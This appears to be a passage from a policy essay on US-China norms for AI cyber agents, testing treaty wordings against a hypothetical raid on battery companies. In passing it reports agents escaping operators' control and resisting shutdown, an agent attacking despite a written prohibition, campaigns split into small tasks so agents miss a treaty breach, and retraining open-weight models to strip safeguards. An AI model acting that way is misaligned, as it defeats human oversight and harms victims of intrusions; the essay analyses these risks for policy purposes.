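In *Cyberwar's New Frontier* (*Foreign Affairs*, April 2026), Brianna Rosen and Jam Kraprayoon, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warned that agents could hide in critical sectors for long periods and then delete enough data to halt much of an economy. Such agents might also escape their operators' control and be impossible to shut down. Rosen and Kraprayoon want governments to build technical defences and restore the institutions that deal with such attacks. They also want new international norms, according to IAPS's *In Foreign Affairs*.

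The United States and China could start by promising not to launch autonomous attacks on each other's critical infrastructure. Both have a selfish reason to agree, because an agent that picks its own route through shared suppliers could also damage systems in the country that launched it. As the essay points out, NotPetya paralysed companies in Russia, though it was presumably never meant to.

A ban limited to autonomous attacks on infrastructure would be hard to verify and easy to evade. When a power station fails, the victim can see the damage but often cannot tell whether an agent or a person decided when to attack. A government could also keep using agents and have an officer trigger the final step. Banning every attack on infrastructure would avoid these problems, but neither military is likely to give up that option for wartime, and a serious attack in peacetime would usually be unlawful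 already.

A narrower ban might work better. Each government could promise not to leave software in the other's infrastructure if that software can do damage without a further command. If B's engineers found a program on a substation's controller that could decide by itself when to wipe the controller, the program would be proof of a breach, though they would still have to show who put it there. An attacker could get round the ban by leaving only a back door and running the agent from outside, but then B could stop the attack by disconnecting the network.

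Governments may not want even this much restraint. An article in Just Security on AI agents and cyber competition argued that states have powerful incentives to push towards highly autonomous systems. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) proposes combining political measures with defensive AI and analogue resilience, the ability to run essential services without computers. A country can build analogue resilience without its rivals' agreement, and it also helps against criminals, who would not be party to any agreement.

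### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article published by the Institute for Law & AI, proposes AI agents that generally obey the government they work for but refuse any action that would break a designated treaty. Governments would write the treaty with these agents in mind and could, for example, bar them from entering key national data networks or attacking critical infrastructure.

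The proposal responds to a familiar problem in arms control. To check how a rival uses its agents, a state would have to look closely at military and intelligence work that the rival will not let it see. If the agents refuse unlawful orders, inspectors might not need to see the orders. Under the article, the deploying state would be responsible for what its agents do, and the agents would not need to be legal persons. This fits the prevailing view that an agent is a tool.

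The agents might not refuse reliably. In the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes attacked despite a written prohibition. Training an agent on a treaty might work better than a written prohibition, but a state would want strong evidence before relying on it.

Operators can also hide a treaty violation from the agent. The group that used Claude Code in 2025 split its campaign into small technical tasks. An agent asked only to test one password may not have enough information to detect that the whole operation violates a treaty.

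Substitution is even harder to prevent. A ministry could show inspectors an agent that follows the treaty but use a different one for hacking. To rule that out, inspectors would have to confirm which model was running on the ministry's machines during an operation, which would again require intrusive monitoring.

The idea is still useful for drafting, because it shows which rules an agent could apply. An agent can often tell that it is about to change a power station's controller, but not whether the ministry will pass a stolen file to a carmaker next year. Any new version of the 2015 promise meant for agents to follow should depend, as far as possible, on facts available at the time of the intrusion.

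### One intrusion for testing the words

With a few changes, the hypothetical raid on 200 battery companies can test every part of the 2015 promise.

State A's defence ministry still wants quieter submarines, but it now pays a private firm to run the agents, and an official approves a list of only 20 companies in state B. The agents reach the other 180 through shared suppliers and reused passwords. One of the three million files they copy contains the weights (learned parameters) of an AI model that a battery company uses to design new materials. The firm emails the ministry daily reports, but nobody there opens them. The weights are among the twelve files that an official in another ministry gives to a carmaker a year later.

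The 2015 wording still catches none of this, because the purpose was military and the later gift was not a theft.

### Unread reports and "knowingly support"

If the ministry's own staff had launched the agents, all 200 break-ins would be the ministry's conduct, even though nobody was watching. Because a contractor launched them, the ministry's responsibility depends on what its officials knew. They knew about 20 of the companies and had only unopened emails about the other 180. "Knowingly" normally refers to knowledge of the theft itself. A government that ignores an unsupervised agent knows only that there is a risk of theft, which is probably not enough.

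A redraft could replace "knowingly support" with "support when it knows or should know", much as the Tallinn Manual does for due diligence. Governments would object, much as Xi did in 2015, that they cannot monitor everyone who receives public money, and that a rival could accuse them without seeing what messages their officials had received.

The duty could be limited to agents that a government runs, pays for or supplies with computing power, a much smaller group than the agents of everyone who takes public money. B can also make A aware of the intrusions by complaining. If B's embassy hands over the technical traces and the same firm's agents are still intruding two weeks later, A can no longer claim that it didn't know.

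Under this change, passive awareness would still not count as support. In September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of copying American models "likely with Chinese government awareness" (NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026)). China called the accusation groundless. Even if it is right, Washington would still have to show that officials had helped the companies in some way.

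Nor would it catch the battery case by itself. The ministry should have known about the 180 extra companies, but it still wanted submarines.

### Purpose when the sorting comes later

Only twelve of the three million files reached the carmaker, so a better clause would apply when somebody selects the files to pass on: "Neither government will give a company information that it obtained through an intrusion, whatever the purpose of the intrusion."

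This moment, however, takes place entirely inside A. Many firms sell to both the public and the army, and technology moves easily between the two. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites research that found dozens of Chinese army procurement contracts for systems built on the models of DeepSeek, a commercial AI company. A could likewise say that the carmaker also builds military trucks.

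B would have some evidence, however, because a company that uses stolen designs eventually sells something. B's companies could plant decoy documents containing distinctive errors among their real ones. If one file in twenty were a decoy and A's official picked twelve at random, the carmaker would have a 46 per cent chance of receiving at least one. With one decoy in a hundred, the chance would be 11 per cent. These figures are only a rough guide, because officials do not pick at random and the carmaker's engineers might spot the error before using it. But a rival's patent application that repeated a planted mistake would be much better evidence than a guess about intentions.

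A clause barring gifts of stolen secrets to any company that also sells to the public could deal with the case of the military truck. It would harm some genuine defence work, which governments may find unacceptable. American officials have said for years that their agencies do not steal secrets for American firms. If that is true, the clause would restrict those agencies very little.

### Model weights and copies made by asking

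Unpublished model weights fit the 2015 text well. Developers guard them, competitors would pay a great deal for them, and copying them normally requires a break-in. A redraft might name them to prevent arguments over whether they are covered. The promise would not protect published weights, because they are not secret.

Copying a model by mass querying, known as distillation, is much harder to classify. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, cites Anthropic's February 2026 report that three Chinese developers had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. He argues that this is probably not trade-secret theft under current American law, because the distiller sees only the model's answers, not its weights or code. An American appeals court let a trade-secret claim proceed over the mass copying of online insurance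 quotes, but those quotes came from a company's private database.

Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* sets out the opposing theory that the secret is everything the model has learned, which the developer offers only through controlled access, so a large enough set of answers extracts what the developer held back. legallayer, in *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, stresses the method instead. American law lists electronic espionage among the improper ways to get a secret, and fake accounts and disguised traffic look like that. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secrets lawyer, told the *New York Times* in June 2026 that courts had not explicitly decided the point (Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*).

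China would have good grounds to object to any clause that treated a model's answers as secrets, because American developers copy one another too. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that AI companies generally do this, and that his own had done so to some extent with OpenAI's models. American developers also trained their models on vast amounts of other people's writing. A rule protecting answers would mainly benefit whoever is ahead, at present the Americans.

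Prohibiting the deception would be more defensible, and Sokhansanj recommends this for domestic law. Each government could promise not to access an AI model, or support others in accessing one, under a false identity or after the provider has blocked the user. If the firm in the battery case had rebuilt the battery model by sending it two million questions under invented names, this promise would cover that, but not a university that asked as many questions under its own name. It would also not cover a company that acts without government support.

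### A cap, or a human decision

Unlike the clauses so far, a cap on scale would not require evidence about what officials knew or what they did with the files. The governments could agree, for example, that neither will break into more than 50 of the other's private organisations in a year.

This limit would be hard to defend in parliament, because B's government would seem to be giving A permission to hack 50 of its companies. Arms control treaties raise the same difficulty, but a limit on warheads does not imply approval of the warheads below it, and the drafters could state this expressly in the text. Counting the intrusions is a bigger problem, because B would have to find them all and prove that A was behind them. If B found only 40 of 200, A would appear to have complied.

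The other option is to require an official to approve each organisation before an agent enters it. An intelligence agency could object that this would slow its work for no benefit, because a tired official will approve anything. At the two to ten minutes per approval in Anthropic's example from 2025, one official could review all 200 battery companies in about 7 to 33 hours of work.

An approval rule has some effect even when approvals are hurried. Under such a rule, the agents in the battery case could not have entered the 180 unlisted companies without asking, and a request for 180 more names might have made somebody stop and think. Csernatoni and Pawlak, in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, observe that authorship and accountability become much harder to trace when machines act at scale for a few people. Requiring approval would create a record of who approved the intrusion into each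 victim, at least inside the government that signed the approval.

B could seldom prove a breach from outside. The speed of the break-ins would sometimes reveal one, since 200 break-ins within ten minutes leave little time for 200 decisions, though A could claim that an official had approved the list the day before.

| Wording | What it catches in the battery case | What B would have to show |
|---|---|---|
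| The 2015 promise | Nothing, because the purpose was military | |
| "Knows or should know" | Nothing, unless the test of purpose also goes | Unread reports, or a complaint that A ignored |
| No gifts of stolen information to companies | The twelve files, including the weights | Traces in the carmaker's products |
| A cap of 50 organisations a year | 150 of the 200 break-ins | That A was behind more than 50 |
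| An official approves each target | The 180 unlisted companies | A's records, or impossible speed |

None of these proposals should simply replace the test of purpose. A cap alone would let A steal from 50 companies purely to help their competitors, and an approval rule alone would let it steal from any number. The most useful combination is probably to ban giving stolen information to companies, require official approval of each target, and keep the 2015 promise in force for thefts whose commercial purpose is clear from the start.

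An approval rule is also diplomatically awkward. Governments rarely admit to spying, and a public text on how officials should authorise break-ins comes close to an admission. The 2015 text was less revealing because it simply left out spying for security. But Trump told reporters in May 2026 that the United States spies on China, so the awkwardness may matter less than it used to.

### What the logs can and cannot prove

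If A's contractor used a commercial AI service, the provider's logs would record any human approvals, as Anthropic's did in 2025, and so would be direct evidence of whether an approval rule was followed. The September advisory on distillation suggests how detailed such records can be. For each accused firm, it lists which American models the firm copied, and in most cases roughly when and for which skills. The executive summary describes the Chinese government's part in the copying only as "likely".

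Distillers try to make their requests look like ordinary use. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges, or about 670 per account, which a keen ordinary customer could reach. Just Security describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed its distillation requests with unrelated ones. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. The American agencies advise providers to compare records with one another and with cloud companies, since a campaign spread over several services may look innocent on each.

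An inspection system based on providers' logs would be one-sided even if the logs were perfect. American companies run many of the leading AI services, so their records would expose Chinese operators far more often than American ones. An American agency could also run a model on its own closed network, where the provider might see nothing. Beijing has little reason to accept companies like Anthropic as inspectors, and Washington would not accept Chinese companies in that role.

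This kind of checking does not work for open-weight models, because no provider sees what they do. A ministry can also retrain one to remove its safeguards, including any training to follow a treaty. Restricting computing power would not help much, because running a few hundred agents takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed to train a leading model.

That leaves the victim's own evidence, which is a reason to prefer rules about things a victim can see. B can see an attack on its power grid and whether an intrusion stops, and it can sometimes see its designs in a rival's product.

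### Notice and a halt on request

A ban would require a government to give up a useful secret weapon and trust its rival to do the same. A duty to give notice would require much less. A government that learned that its own agents, or a company's, had escaped would have to warn the other side within a fixed time, perhaps three days. It might still keep quiet, but its silence would look bad if the victim later found out. OpenAI told Australia about the break-in at the Medicare portal 30 days after discovering it. That would have clearly breached a three-day rule, provided the United States had passed the duty on to its companies.

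A rule requiring a halt on request would go further. B would send A the technical traces of an intrusion, and A would stop the activity within, say, 24 hours. The text would state that stopping is not an admission of responsibility. Under one of the 2015 UN norms, states should already do something similar when the target is critical infrastructure, but the norm sets no deadline.

A could misuse the requests to learn which of its operations B has discovered. B would therefore not report intrusions it preferred to watch, and would use the system mainly when an intrusion was doing damage or had clearly gone wrong. In those cases, A may well want to be told. The promise would also push governments to build agents they can stop, which matters if Rosen and Kraprayoon are right to worry that some could prove impossible to shut down.

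Hotlines have not always worked. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Rules on notice and halts are still more realistic than bans, because each side can check the other's behaviour from its own territory and neither has to reveal its methods.

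### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The two governments have moved a little in this direction. Their last official talks on AI before the May 2026 Beijing summit were in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch, because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. At the Beijing summit, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue but did not formally set it up, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026).

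On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he had proposed a system for the US and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. The two countries adopted a version of it at their Washington summit a few days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical sentences from the White House and China's State Council. The two governments set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, due to meet in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

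Neither text defines an incident. As of 17 November, public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Without alert thresholds, each government decides for itself whether an event that embarrasses it counts as an incident, and the governments would probably disagree about whether an AI agent caught copying files does.

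Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism requires only an acceptance that both countries are vulnerable, not strategic trust. He suggested named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, doubted that the two sides would use the mechanism effectively, and Lim and Kok note that it leaves out private companies. That is a serious gap, because a government can pass on only what its companies have noticed and reported, and companies ran the agents in most of the known accidents of 2026, including the swarm of 700 OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July.

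A wider agreement looks unlikely for now. When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's objection to global rules does not rule out promises between the two countries.

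Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that a human must always be involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). In 2024 Xi and President Biden affirmed a similar principle for the use of nuclear weapons. Copying a battery company's files is not a major military action, but shutting down a power grid with software might be. The two governments could settle this by listing the operations the agreement covers, starting with attacks on infrastructure. Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariffs are already on the agenda.
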